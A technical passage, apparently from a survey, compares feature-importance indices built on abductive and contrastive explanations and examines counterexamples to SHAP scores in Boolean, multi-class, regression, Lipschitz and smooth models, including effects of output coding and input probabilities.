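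The last column gives a better reason for choosing between the indices. The AXps and CXps of an instance determine each other, so both columns contain the same information. But the Holler–Packel index ranks feature 2 first when it counts AXps and feature 1 first when it counts CXps. The Deegan–Packel and responsibility indices each have a tie for first in one column but not the other. Only the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices give identical scores in both columns, and Létoffé and colleagues prove that Banzhaf always does. Someone who treats "why" and "why not" as separate questions may accept two rankings, but someone who wants a single measure of importance has good reason to prefer Shapley–Shubik or Banzhaf.

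Létoffé and colleagues also construct cases against two of the simpler indices. In the first, the AXps are {1}, {2,3,4,5,6} and {2,3,4,5,7}. The Holler–Packel index gives feature 1 a score of 1/3 and features 2 to 5 a score of 2/3 each, although feature 1 is enough to guarantee the prediction by itself and each of the others needs four other features to do so. The Shapley–Shubik scores are 17/21 for feature 1 and 3/70 for each of features 2 to 5.

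The second case challenges the responsibility index. One AXp is {1,8}, and ten others combine feature 2 with two of the features 3 to 7. Feature 1 scores 1/2 and feature 2 only 1/3, because the index depends only on the size of the smallest AXp containing each feature. Létoffé and colleagues find it apparent that feature 2 matters more, and the Shapley–Shubik index also ranks it higher, with 5/14 for feature 2 and 4/21 for feature 1. These judgments rest on intuition, though, and a person who wants to verify as few values as possible might still prefer to start with {1,8}.

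*Axiomatic Aggregations* proves symmetry for its three indices and Létoffé and colleagues deny it, but the two papers use different conditions. Létoffé and colleagues require interchangeable players to get equal scores in any game, and their counterexample uses a game other than the sufficiency game. When the formulas score features by their AXps, interchangeable features get equal scores.

Létoffé and colleagues also propose a coverage score, which has no counterpart in voting theory. It is the share of all inputs that match the instance on at least one AXp containing the feature. In the four-feature example, the scores are 1/2, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Small AXps count for more because more inputs match them.

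### Credit for ruling out adversarial examples

All these indices treat a set of features that almost guarantees the prediction the same as one that contributes nothing to it. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) argues that this discards useful information. Its AxFi scores credit a set for each minimal adversarial example it excludes, even if others remain.

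Because the features changed in such an example form a CXp, fixing any one of them rules it out. For each CXp Y, let w(Y) be the number of adversarial examples that change exactly the features in Y. If there are k CXps, the worth of a set S is

v(S) = (1/k) × the sum of w(Y) over the CXps Y that share a feature with S.

This game is a sum of simple games, one for each CXp. In each of them, the first member of the CXp to arrive earns all the credit, and every member is equally likely to be first. By additivity, the Shapley value of feature i is therefore

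(1/k) × the sum of w(Y)/|Y| over the CXps Y containing i.

The Banzhaf version replaces |Y| with 2^(|Y| − 1). Relevant features always have positive scores, and irrelevant ones score zero. If every weight is 1, the Shapley version is the Deegan–Packel index applied to CXps. In the four-feature example, each CXp has one adversarial example, so every weight is 1 and the scores are 5/12, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/6.

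The weights matter when features have more than two values. Huang and colleagues use a classifier whose three features have 3, 2 and 3 possible values. At their instance, fixing any two features guarantees the prediction, but fixing only one does not. The AXps and CXps are therefore the same sets: {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. The three features play identical roles in the sufficiency game, so every index in the table gives them equal scores.

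But there are seven minimal adversarial examples. One changes features 1 and 2, four change features 1 and 3, and two change features 2 and 3. Fixing feature 3 alone excludes six of the seven, fixing feature 1 excludes five, and fixing feature 2 excludes three. The AxFi scores for features 1, 2 and 3 are 5/6, 1/2 and 1, so feature 3 ranks first.

This detail is useful to someone worried about attacks, but part of it comes from how the data encode the features. The classifier treats the values 0 and 1 of feature 3 identically. Merging them into one value reduces the number of adversarial examples to four, and features 1 and 3 then tie at 1/2. In their software, Huang and colleagues use the proportion of adversarial examples among the possible changes instead of the number. Feature 3 then still scores higher than feature 1 after the merge, so proportions seem the better choice.

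The scores can also rank a necessary feature last. Suppose the CXps are {1}, with one adversarial example, and {2,3}, with five. Feature 1 belongs to both AXps, {1,2} and {1,3}, and changing it alone can change the prediction. Yet feature 1 scores 1/2, while features 2 and 3 score 5/4 each. Huang and colleagues use this case to prove that their scores violate monotonicity with respect to AXps, though they satisfy the corresponding condition for CXps. The weighted scores are therefore unsuitable for anyone who expects a necessary feature to rank at least as high as the others.

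### The cost of listing AXps

The Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices require a complete list of AXps, which can be far too long to produce. Huang and colleagues describe a decision tree built from blocks of three features. Guaranteeing the prediction requires fixing either one particular feature or the other two in every block. Each block adds two CXps but doubles the number of AXps. With 20 blocks, there are 60 features, 40 CXps and 1,048,576 AXps.

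In this tree, the FFA scores can be computed without listing the AXps. Every feature belongs to exactly half of the AXps, so all 60 score 1/2, including the 20 that can secure a block alone. The example therefore counts against the Holler–Packel index as well as against listing AXps. AxFi scores are easy to compute here because the computation uses only the CXps. Huang and colleagues prove that computing AxFi scores takes polynomial time for decision trees in general, whereas computing the responsibility index is NP-hard even for decision trees, since it involves finding a smallest AXp.

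The CXps determine the AXps, and therefore the FFA scores, but the scores are generally hard to compute even from a short list of CXps. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) shows that computing them is #P-hard even when all the CXps are given and each has only two features.

FFA is hard to compute because it can be used to count AXps. Suppose each CXp contains two features, so that features can be drawn as points and CXps as lines between them. The AXps are then the minimal sets of points that touch every line, and counting such sets is a known #P-complete problem. Suppose there are N of them, and a new feature u is joined to every existing point. An AXp of the enlarged problem either consists of u and one of the N original AXps, or leaves out u and contains all the other features. So u is in N of the N + 1 AXps and its FFA is N/(N + 1), which means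 anyone who could compute the FFA efficiently could also find N.

In practice, researchers list AXps for as long as time allows. The algorithm of Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey repeats three steps:

1. Choose a new minimal set of features that hits every AXp found so far.
2. Check whether letting these features vary can change the prediction. If it can, record the set as a CXp.
3. If it cannot, the remaining features guarantee the prediction, so remove features from them until an AXp is left, and record it.

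The algorithm searches for CXps and finds AXps as a by-product, but it usually finds many AXps before its first CXp. These AXps tend to be varied, because each new one omits at least one feature of every earlier one. Later the algorithm rarely finds AXps, so Yu and colleagues developed a version that switches to searching for them directly once it starts finding them less often.

Varied AXps are not the same as a random sample, and scores from a partial list can be badly wrong. One possible run on the four-feature example finds {2,4}, then {1}, then {2,3}. If it stops after two AXps, the FFA scores are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 1/2. Feature 3 scores zero even though it is relevant, and feature 2, which has the highest score on the full list, ties with features 1 and 4.

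Collecting AXps at random doesn't necessarily help. If one repeatedly starts with all four features and tries to drop them in random order, 7/12 of the runs end in {1}, although it is only one of three AXps. Scoring features by how often their AXps turn up would give feature 1 a score of 7/12 and feature 2 a score of 5/12, which reverses their true FFA order. Removing duplicates fixes this only once all three AXps have been found.

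Exact Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf scores depend on all the sufficient sets, which, as Létoffé and colleagues point out, can be exponentially many. But one can estimate both indices by random sampling, as nuSHAP does for the corrected SHAP scores. This is a substantial advantage over counting AXps when a model is too large for exact scores.

The time needed also varies greatly between models. Huang and colleagues computed Deegan–Packel scores for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. The average instance took over 500 times as long on a vehicle dataset as on a diabetes dataset. AxFi scores were three to four times faster to compute than Deegan–Packel scores for classification trees but five to six times slower for logistic regression, even though Huang and colleagues estimated the weights from 5,000 samples per CXp.

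### Choosing an index

The choice of index also affects feature rankings for trained models. Huang and colleagues compared the Shapley version of AxFi with the Deegan–Packel index on 50 test instances from each of ten datasets. They measured how similar the rankings were on a scale from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top features. Average similarity ranged from 0.08 to 0.79 across datasets, compared with 0.83 to 0.97 between the Shapley and Banzhaf versions of AxFi. The rankings therefore depended more on what the scores count than on whether the Shapley or Banzhaf formula combined the counts.

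Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, offer a guide to choosing a power index for explanations and conclude that no single index is best. They agree with Létoffé and colleagues that the failures of SHAP scores are not necessarily caused by the Shapley value, and argue that an index can give a suitable answer only if the game matches the question. They advise deciding first what the players are, such as single features or groups of features that belong together, and then which properties matter for the intended use.

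Naudot and colleagues suggest that a leave-one-out score may be appropriate for decisions about individual features. This score is the worth of the full feature set minus the worth of the set without the feature, so its sign always matches the effect of removing that feature. In the sufficiency game, the score is 1 for necessary features and 0 for all others. All four features in the example score 0, because any three of them still guarantee the prediction. These scores are correct but don't help someone who wants a ranking. For a broader picture of how features contribute across sets, Naudot and colleagues recommend the Shapley or Banzhaf index.

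They also discuss the Owen value, which applies the Shapley formula first between groups of features and then within each group. In their fraud-detection example, a location mismatch, a foreign IP address and VPN use form a natural group because all three suggest a suspicious login. The Owen value accounts for this grouping while still scoring each feature separately.

Grouping can undo the guarantee about relevance, however. If features 1 and 2 form one group and features 3 and 4 form another in the four-feature example, the Owen values in the sufficiency game are 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, so two relevant features score zero. Feature 3 is critical only in {2,3}, which contains one feature from each group, and the Owen value gives no weight to such a set. A user who needs zero to mean "irrelevant" can't combine this game with arbitrary groups.

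Naudot and colleagues recommend checking how the results would change under other indices before choosing one. In the four-feature example, none of the seven indices ranks feature 3 or 4 above feature 1 or 2, but the order of the top two depends on the index. A user choosing between those two must first decide whether it matters more that feature 1 is an AXp by itself or that feature 2 belongs to more AXps.

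## Whether the counterexamples extend beyond small Boolean functions

Replacing SHAP scores with another measure is worthwhile only if they disagree with relevance in more than a few unusual cases. Most of the counterexamples so far have three or four yes/no features, and several were built on purpose. Huang and Marques-Silva recognized that such cases might occur only in very small functions, or in a negligible share of all functions, so they ran an exhaustive search and gave proofs for larger functions.

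### All Boolean functions of four features

A Boolean function of four features assigns 0 or 1 to each of 16 inputs, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions. For the February 2023 preprint, Huang and Marques-Silva examined every function at every input, a total of 1,048,576 instances. Their program computed the exact SHAP scores and the relevant features directly from each function's 16 outputs.

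| Issue | Functions with the issue in at least one instance | Share of functions | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1: irrelevant feature, nonzero score | 65,320 | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| I2: irrelevant feature above a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| I3: relevant feature, zero score | 7,800 | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| I4: nonzero irrelevant and zero relevant feature together | 2,592 | 3.96% | 5,728 |

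The shares of functions make the issues look more common than they are for single predictions, because a function counts as having an issue if just one of its 16 instances has it. The last column implies that at most 10% of instances have I2, 4% have I3 and 0.5% have I4.

Each occurrence of I1 is an irrelevant feature with a nonzero score, and one instance can have up to three. Counting the functions with each possible collection of CXps gives 816,384 irrelevant features, so about 96% of irrelevant features get a nonzero score. Irrelevant features appear in 56% of the instances. In the other 44%, every feature is relevant, so I1 cannot occur.

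The 216 functions without I1 include the parity functions, which output 1 when an odd number of features are 1. Changing any single feature changes their output, so every feature is relevant at every instance.

In more than 1,500 instances, or roughly one in 700, every irrelevant feature had a larger score than every relevant one. The instance that Huang and Marques-Silva print is the I5 example with the outputs reversed and the features relabelled.

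They also searched the functions of three features but give figures only for functions of four. The 256 three-feature functions are few enough to work through by hand. Among them, 1,296 of the 1,632 irrelevant features have nonzero scores, and the other 336 never affect the function's value. But no irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one (I2), so I2 requires at least four features. One of the closest cases is the three-feature version of the I5 example, in which the two relevant features narrowly outrank the irrelevant one.

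A complete search soon becomes impossible as features are added, because there are about 4.3 billion Boolean functions of five features and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of six. Huang and Marques-Silva report similar observations for a fraction of the larger functions but give no percentages.

The four-feature percentages are also a poor guide to larger models. A search that treats all functions alike amounts to choosing each output by a coin toss. In such a function, feature i can be irrelevant only if changing it alone leaves the prediction the same, which has probability 1/2. In addition, {i, j} must not be a CXp for any other feature j, which has probability 3/4 for each j. With n features, the probability that feature i is irrelevant is therefore at most

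½ × (3/4)ⁿ⁻¹.

With 20 features, this is about 0.2%, so at most 4% of instances have any irrelevant feature. But a random function of 20 features has over a million instances, so it would very likely still show I1 in at least one of them. So the share of functions with an issue can stay close to 100% while the share of instances with one falls towards zero.

The search shows that the counterexamples are not rare among small Boolean functions, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in models that people use. Trained models differ from functions with random outputs. A decision tree, for example, may need only a few of its features to guarantee a prediction, which leaves many others irrelevant.

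### Constructions for any number of features

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva extend the method behind their example functions to any number of features.

The construction for I1 uses two functions f and g of the same features, where g is 1 wherever f is 1 and also at one or more other inputs. A new feature selects f when it is 0 and g when it is 1. In the chosen instance, the new feature is 1 and the other features have values where g is 0, so the prediction is 0. At those values, f is also 0.

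The new feature is irrelevant because it can be dropped from any set of features that guarantees the prediction. If such a set contains the new feature, then g is 0 at every input that agrees with the instance on the rest of the set. Since f is 0 wherever g is 0, the prediction stays 0 whatever value the new feature takes.

Its SHAP score is nonzero because its contribution to a coalition S is

½ × [average of g with S fixed − average of f with S fixed].

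This is never negative, and it is positive for the empty coalition because g is 1 at more inputs than f. The contributions can't cancel, so the score is positive.

The I1 example, x1 AND (x2 OR x3) at (0,0,1), comes from the functions f = x1 AND x2 and g = x1. The new feature, x3, contributes 1/8 to the empty coalition and 1/4 to {2}. Weighted by 1/3 and 1/6, these contributions sum to 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/12, which is the score of 0.083 reported earlier.

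This construction also covers ordinary cases. Its condition on f and g requires only that raising the new feature from 0 to 1 never lowers the output. So in any monotonic Boolean classifier, a feature that the classifier uses is irrelevant but has a nonzero score whenever its value favours the class that was not predicted. For example, if good grades never hurt an applicant and sometimes help, a rejected applicant with good grades is an instance of I1.

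So I1 is common. It is also the easiest issue for a defender of SHAP to accept, since a positive score for good grades correctly reflects that they made admission more likely.

For I3, the new feature switches between two copies of one function, each with its own features. The instance gives both copies the same values, and both output 1. When the switch joins a coalition, it changes the average by half the difference between the two copies' averages. Replacing each fixed feature with its counterpart in the other copy gives a coalition of the same size, and therefore the same Shapley weight, but reverses the sign of the switch's contribution. The contributions therefore cancel, and the switch's score is exactly zero.

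The switch is still relevant because an AXp of the selected copy guarantees the prediction only if the switch is also fixed. Otherwise, the other copy could determine the output.

The I4 construction combines these two ideas. One new feature switches between two copies, as in I3, but the instance is one where both copies output 0. A second new feature chooses between this switched function and the AND of the two copies. The switched function is 1 wherever the AND is 1, so by the I1 argument the second feature is irrelevant but has a nonzero score. The first feature remains relevant with a score of zero.

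As published, the I3 construction needs an odd number of features and the I4 construction an even number. Adding a feature that the classifier ignores extends both to the remaining sizes, because a null player does not change the other features' Shapley values.

For I5, the starting function has m features, with m at least 3, and is 1 only at the inputs that differ from the instance in exactly one feature. The new feature must also be 1 for the output to be 1. Huang and Marques-Silva derive the irrelevant feature's score,

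φ(new) = (2ᵐ⁺¹ − m − 2) / [(m + 1) × 2ᵐ⁺¹].

The other m features are interchangeable, so they have equal scores, and by the efficiency axiom each score is −φ(new)/m − 1/2ᵐ⁺¹. The table shows the effect of increasing m.

| Relevant features (m) | Score of the irrelevant feature | Score of each relevant feature | Inputs with output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.172 | −0.120 | 3 of 16 |
| 9 | 0.099 | −0.012 | 9 of 1,024 |
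| 20 | 0.048 | −0.0024 | 20 of 2,097,152 |

The misranking gets worse with size. With 20 relevant features, the irrelevant one scores about 20 times as much as any of them. But the classifier also becomes less realistic, since it outputs 0 almost everywhere and all its exceptions lie right next to the instance being explained. The construction proves that I5 occurs at arbitrarily large sizes, but training is unlikely to produce such models.

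Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for any number of features from seven upwards, an irrelevant feature can have a larger SHAP score than a relevant one, even when both scores are positive.

Létoffé and colleagues later added a sixth issue, I6, in which an irrelevant and a relevant feature have scores of the same sign, regardless of which score is larger. The three-feature I1 example already meets this weak requirement, with scores of −0.417 and −0.042 for features 1 and 2. They also prove that reversing all of a Boolean classifier's outputs preserves every issue, so predictions of 1 are as prone to these issues as predictions of 0.

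### How much the lower bounds prove

Huang and Marques-Silva also give lower bounds on how many functions of n features have each issue. For four features, one can compare three of the bounds with the search results.

| Issue | Lower bound for n features | Bound at n = 4 | Found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 2^(2^(n−1)) − n − 3 | 249 | 65,320 |
| I2 | 2^(2^(n−2) − n + 1) − 1 | 1 | 40,448 |
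| I4 | 2^(2^((n−2)/2)) − 2 | 2 | 2,592 |

The bound for I3, 2^(2^((n−1)/2)) − 2, applies to odd n and gives 2 of the 256 functions of three features and 14 of the 4.3 billion functions of five. I5 has no comparable bound because its proof uses one particular function for each size.

These bounds are very large, but they cover only a tiny share of all functions. For ten features, the I1 bound is close to 2⁵¹² out of 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, or about one in 2⁵¹². The bounds show that the issues exist at every size, but they give almost no information about how common the issues are.

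Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds "fairly loose", and the I1 bound is easy to improve because it counts only one function f for each g. Counting every suitable pair gives 6,050 functions of four features, or 9% of the total. Even this improved bound falls to about 1% for five features, although the search suggests that the true share is far higher. Huang and Marques-Silva leave the actual distribution of the issues to further research.

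### More feature values and more classes

Boolean classifiers are a narrow category, so Huang and Marques-Silva's *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* also considers features with more than two values and classifiers with more than two classes. In one of its examples, x1 is 0 or 1, and x2 and x3 can each be 0, 1 or 2. The classifier predicts class 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it predicts class 2 if x2 and x3 are both 2, and class 0 otherwise.

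At (1,2,2), the prediction is 1 and only feature 1 is relevant. Feature 1 has a SHAP score of 1/54, while the irrelevant features 2 and 3 each score 5/27, ten times as much.

A two-feature classifier makes the pattern easier to see. Let the output be α when x1 = 1, β when x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, and γ when both are 0. At (1,1), the scores are

- φ(1) = (4α − 3β − γ)/8
- φ(2) = (β − γ)/8.

If α differs from both β and γ, then feature 1 alone determines whether the output is α, and feature 2 is irrelevant. But feature 1 has a SHAP score of zero whenever α = (3β + γ)/4. With α = 3, β = 4 and γ = 0, for example, the score is 0 for feature 1 and 1/2 for feature 2. Infinitely many choices of class numbers satisfy this equation, and Huang and Marques-Silva give a similar family with three features.

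These families show that the counterexamples do not require two classes or one particular set of values. But whether the SHAP score is zero still depends on the numbers assigned to the classes, so someone who regards those numbers as only labels can call the counterexamples artificial.

### Regression

That objection does not apply to regression models, because their outputs are already quantities. The regression tree in the December 2024 paper by Létoffé and colleagues has the same two-feature structure, with α = 1, β = 3/2 and γ = −1/2. The formulas give its scores of 0 and 1/4 at (1,1).

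Fixing x1 = 1 determines the output, yet SHAP assigns the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction of 3/4 to feature 2.

The paper generalizes this to outputs of 1, 1 + 2t and 1 − 6t for any nonzero t, which give scores of 0 and t, so the irrelevant feature's score can be arbitrarily large. But that score is always one eighth of the gap between the two outputs at x1 = 0.

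In regression, a relevant feature with a score of zero is not surprising by itself, because the only feature of a one-feature model scores zero whenever the prediction equals the average output. The examples of Létoffé and colleagues are stronger because they also contain an irrelevant feature with a nonzero score.

The next counterexamples are not restricted to a few output values. In one model, x1 and x2 can be any real numbers from −1/2 to 3/2. The output is x1 when x1 is at least 1/2. When x1 is below 1/2, the output is x2 + 1 if x2 is at least 1/2 and x2 − 2 otherwise. At (1,1), the average output is 1/2 with neither feature fixed, 3/2 with x2 fixed and 1 with x1 fixed. Feature 1 again scores 0, and feature 2 scores 1/2.

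This model jumps at x1 = 1/2, which many regression models do not do. Létoffé and colleagues therefore constructed a Lipschitz-continuous one, whose output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input. Researchers limit this constant to make models robust against adversarial examples, so one might hope that it would also make their scores better behaved.

The published formula has four pieces and a parameter, which Létoffé and colleagues set to 1/4 in their April 2026 overview. For that value, and for features between 0 and 2, it simplifies to

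output = 1 + s × (x1 − 1),

where the slope s depends on the features:

| | x2 at most 1 | x2 at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 at most 1 | 1 | 7x2 − 6 |
| x1 at least 1 | 2 | 3 − x2 |

The slope is always positive, so the output is 1 exactly when x1 = 1. Feature 2 affects only how fast the output moves away from 1 as x1 changes. The average output is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 5/4 with x2 = 1, and 1 with x1 = 1. These averages match those of the two-feature model with yes/no inputs, so the SHAP scores are again 0 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2.

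Lipschitz continuity is a mild condition, since any model made of finitely many smooth pieces that join without jumps over a bounded range satisfies it for some constant. In this example, the slope in x1 reaches 8. The result shows that Lipschitz continuity does not prevent the mismatch, but models with both a small Lipschitz constant and some further restriction could still have better guarantees.

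The December 2024 paper also proves that the mismatch exists in arbitrarily differentiable models, which have no corners at all. A polynomial is enough to see why:

output = 1 + (x1 − 1)² × [1 − 6(x2 − 1)²],

with both features again uniform between 0 and 2. At (1,1), the prediction is 1, and x1 = 1 guarantees it. The average output is 2/3 with nothing fixed and 4/3 with x2 fixed, so feature 1 scores ½ × (1/3 − 1/3) = 0 and feature 2 scores 1/3. Smoothness does not help because the cancellation depends on averages over whole ranges of inputs, and smooth functions can have the same averages as functions with jumps.

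### Relevance depends on a tolerance

For regression models, Létoffé and colleagues count two outputs as the same prediction if they are within a tolerance δ of each other. A feature's relevance therefore depends on δ, but its SHAP score does not.

The polynomial shows the effect at (1,1):

- If δ is below 1, the only AXp is {1}, and feature 2 is irrelevant.
- If δ is at least 1 but below 5, fixing x2 = 1 also keeps the output close enough. The AXps are {1} and {2}, so both features are relevant.
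- If δ is 5 or more, every output counts as the same, and no feature is relevant.

Feature 2's score of 1/3 violates the critics' standard in the first and last cases but not in the middle one. For the model with the jump, Létoffé and colleagues suggest a tolerance below 1/4. Their conclusion holds for a wider range of tolerances, since {1} remains the only AXp for any tolerance below 1.

A tolerance can also create a mismatch in a model whose SHAP scores few people would question. Suppose the output is 10x1 + x2, with binary features, and the instance is (1,1). The SHAP scores are 5 and 1/2, in proportion to the two features' effects. With a tolerance of 0, both features are relevant. With a tolerance of 1, fixing x1 is enough to keep the output within the tolerance, so x2 becomes irrelevant. Its score of 1/2 then counts as issue I1, even though it accurately measures x2's small effect.

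The examples where the only relevant feature gets a zero score are harder to dismiss in this way, because feature 1 has large effects that cancel. Even so, a claim that SHAP scores mislead for a regression model is incomplete without the tolerance and a reason for choosing it. In a house-price model, an error of $1,000 may not matter to a buyer but may matter to someone checking whether the model treats two neighbourhoods alike.

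## Whether the misrankings depend on output coding and input probabilities

Computing a SHAP score requires choosing numbers to represent the model's outputs and a probability for each input. Most of the counterexamples use class numbers, or 0 and 1, and treat all inputs as equally likely. If the misrankings disappeared under other reasonable choices, they would be due more to how the examples were set up than to SHAP itself.

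### Recoding the outputs

In the *Communications of the ACM* decision tree, the only relevant feature scores zero because the calculation treats the class names 0, 1, 4 and 7 as quantities. A more natural approach is to code the output separately for each class, as 1 if the model predicts that class and 0 if it doesn't. At the instance (1,1,2), where the model predicts class 1, the SHAP scores are as follows.

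| Output explained | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it class 0? | −5/12 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Is it class 1? | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Is it class 4? | −1/36 | −1/36 | −1/36 |
| Is it class 7? | −1/18 | 1/36 | −1/18 |
| The class number | 0 | 1/12 | −1/2 |

By additivity, the last row is the sum of the other four, each multiplied by its class number. For feature 1, this gives 1/2 − 4/36 − 7/18 = 0. The zero therefore combines scores for different classes, with weights that depend on how the classes are numbered. Only the second row, which matches the same-prediction game, gives the scores for the class that the model predicted, and that row has no misranking.

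The same thing happens with the tree that illustrated nuSHAP, which predicts class 1 exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1. When the tree outputs class numbers, those two features score 0 and the irrelevant features have nonzero scores. When the output is instead 1 for class 1 and 0 for any other class, the two relevant features score 3/8 each and the others score 0.

People rarely apply SHAP to class numbers. They usually use it to explain the probability that a classifier gives to one class, or the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the probability of the alternative. These two trees are therefore weak evidence against SHAP as people use it.

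In the Boolean examples, changing the numbers assigned to the two classes only rescales the SHAP scores or flips their signs, so all five issues remain.

Recoding the output also does not solve the problem for regression, where the outputs are real quantities. Replacing each output with whether it equals the predicted value would give the relevant feature of the two-feature regression tree a score of 1/2 and the other 0, but would discard the size of the differences between outputs.

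Changing the scale of the output keeps information about the sizes of the predictions but may do little to correct the misranking. Suppose a model of the same shape predicts a house price of $300,000 when x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it predicts $350,000 if x2 = 1 and $150,000 if x2 = 0. At (1,1), the scores in dollars are 0 for feature 1 and 25,000 for feature 2. If the model predicts the natural logarithm of the price instead, the scores are about 0.029 and 0.106, so feature 2, which is irrelevant, still scores more than three times as much as feature 1, which is relevant.

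### Explaining probabilities and log-odds

Probabilities and log-odds avoid arbitrary class numbers, but they can also produce misrankings that the 0/1 output doesn't have. Consider a logistic regression model with three yes/no features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

log-odds of class 1 = 2x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 − 3.5.

The model predicts class 1 when the log-odds are positive. At (1,1,0) they are 0.5, so the prediction is 1. Fixing features 1 and 2 guarantees this prediction whatever x3 is. No other pair does, so {1,2} is the only AXp and feature 3 is irrelevant.

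| Output explained | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class, 0 or 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.167 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.172 | 0.172 | −0.222 |
| Log-odds of class 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |

With the usual outputs, the irrelevant feature ranks first. On the log-odds scale, each score is the feature's weight times the distance between its value and its average, so the feature with the largest weight has the largest score. That feature is irrelevant here because its value counts against class 1 and the other two features together outweigh it.

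This result occurs in any logistic regression with independent, evenly split yes/no features whenever the feature with the largest weight counts against the prediction but the other features together outweigh it, so it does not require a contrived classifier. Yet the scores are hard to call wrong, because x3 = 0 did lower the log-odds by more than either of the other features raised them. Explaining probabilities or log-odds therefore resolves the complaint about class numbers but not the disagreement about what a score should measure.

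### Changing the input probabilities

Huang and Marques-Silva consider only uniform inputs in their proofs. Switching between conditional and marginal (also called interventional) SHAP would not avoid the counterexamples, because the two coincide when features are independent.

Changing the input probabilities does affect the misrankings. In the I5 example, the classifier outputs 1 when x4 = 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. Feature 4 is irrelevant at (1,1,1,1) but has the top score there. Suppose x4 is 1 with probability p, while the other features are still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

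Let g be a coalition's average output once feature 4 is fixed to 1. Without feature 4 the average is p × g, so feature 4 contributes (1 − p) × g. The value of g is 3/8, 1/2, 1/2 or 0 when zero, one, two or three of the other features are fixed, and each case has a total weight of 1/4. Therefore

φ(4) = (1 − p) × 1/4 × (3/8 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 0) = 11(1 − p)/32.

The four scores must add up to the prediction minus the average output, which is −3p/8. The other three features share the rest equally, so each has a score of −(11 + p)/96.

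| Probability that x4 = 1 | Score of feature 4 | Score of each relevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.309 | −0.116 |
| 0.5 | 0.172 | −0.120 |
| 0.9 | 0.034 | −0.124 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.125 |

Feature 4 ranks first only while p, the probability that x4 = 1, is below 11/17 (about 0.65). If x4 is usually 1, finding that value in the instance hardly changes the expected output, and the ranking looks sensible. But the score stays nonzero until p reaches 1, so I1 still occurs at values of p where I5 no longer does.

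The probabilities of the other three features matter less. If each of them is 1 with probability q, feature 4 ranks first whenever

(1 − p)(3q² + 2q + 1) > 6pq².

When p is 1/2 or less, this is true for every q strictly between 0 and 1. The misranking therefore requires only that x4 = 1 not be too common, rather than a finely tuned distribution.

How far the other issues depend on the probabilities varies. In a monotonic Boolean classifier, a feature that the classifier uses has a nonzero score under any independent probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so no such choice removes I1 from these classifiers. The exact zeros in I3 are more delicate. In the three-feature example (x1 AND NOT x3) OR (x2 AND x3) at (1,1,1), let a, b and r be the probabilities that x1, x2 and x3 are 1. The score of the switch, x3, is

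φ(3) = (1 − r)(b − a)/2.

With r below 1, it is zero only if a = b. But with a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and r = 0.5, it is only 0.025, so a user would probably still overlook the feature.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

In practice, people estimate the input probabilities from data, so they know them only roughly. In *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024) study how this uncertainty affects the SHAP scores of Boolean classifiers with independent features. They show that a score is a polynomial in the input probabilities in which no probability is squared, as in the formulas above.

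One of their classifiers outputs 1 when at most one of three features is 1. At (0,0,0), the score of the third feature is

φ(3) = p3 × (3p1 + 3p2 − 4p1p2)/6,

where each p is the probability that the feature is 1. With p1 = p2 = 1/2, the third feature scores 0.25 and the others 0.1875 if p3 is 3/4. If p3 is 1/4, it scores about 0.08 and the others about 0.15. The classifier treats the three features identically, and any two of them form an AXp, so their corrected SHAP scores are 1/3 each in both cases. The SHAP ranking here comes entirely from how common the values are.

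If each probability lies somewhere in a known range, one can compute a feature's lowest and highest possible scores. The score changes linearly with each probability, so both extremes occur at combinations where every probability is at one end of its range. But the number of such combinations doubles with every feature. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a score can reach a given level is NP-complete even for decision trees, whose scores are easy to compute when the probabilities are known. Deciding whether a score can be zero, or can be positive under some probabilities and negative under others, is also NP-complete for these trees.

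They then trained a decision tree on California housing data, with eight features converted to yes/no values, and explained 20 predictions. They estimated a range for each feature's probability from how much it varied across five samples of the data. For one prediction, with samples of 0.4% of the data, distance from the ocean ranked above income in all but 4 of the 256 combinations of lowest and highest probabilities. With larger samples, that order no longer changed. Across all 20 predictions, the top three features still depended on the probabilities in four cases with samples of 6.4%, and the full ranking did in ten cases with samples of 12.8%.

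The experiment by Cifuentes and colleagues shows that ordinary sampling error can change a ranking even when the model and the instance stay the same. But they didn't compare these rankings with AXps, so the experiment does not show how many of them the critics would call misleading. They also assumed that the features are independent, which is doubtful for data that include both latitude and longitude.

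### Baselines

A baseline is the extreme case in which a single input has all the probability. Létoffé and colleagues argue that baseline scores are well defined only if every feature has two values and the baseline differs from the instance in every feature. Otherwise, changing the model's output at an input not used to compute the scores could change the AXps but not the scores.

The critics' two-feature example of a misleading baseline is less convincing because it again treats class labels as quantities. If the output is instead coded as 1 for class 1 and 0 for any other class, the two features' scores change from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0, as the critics would want.

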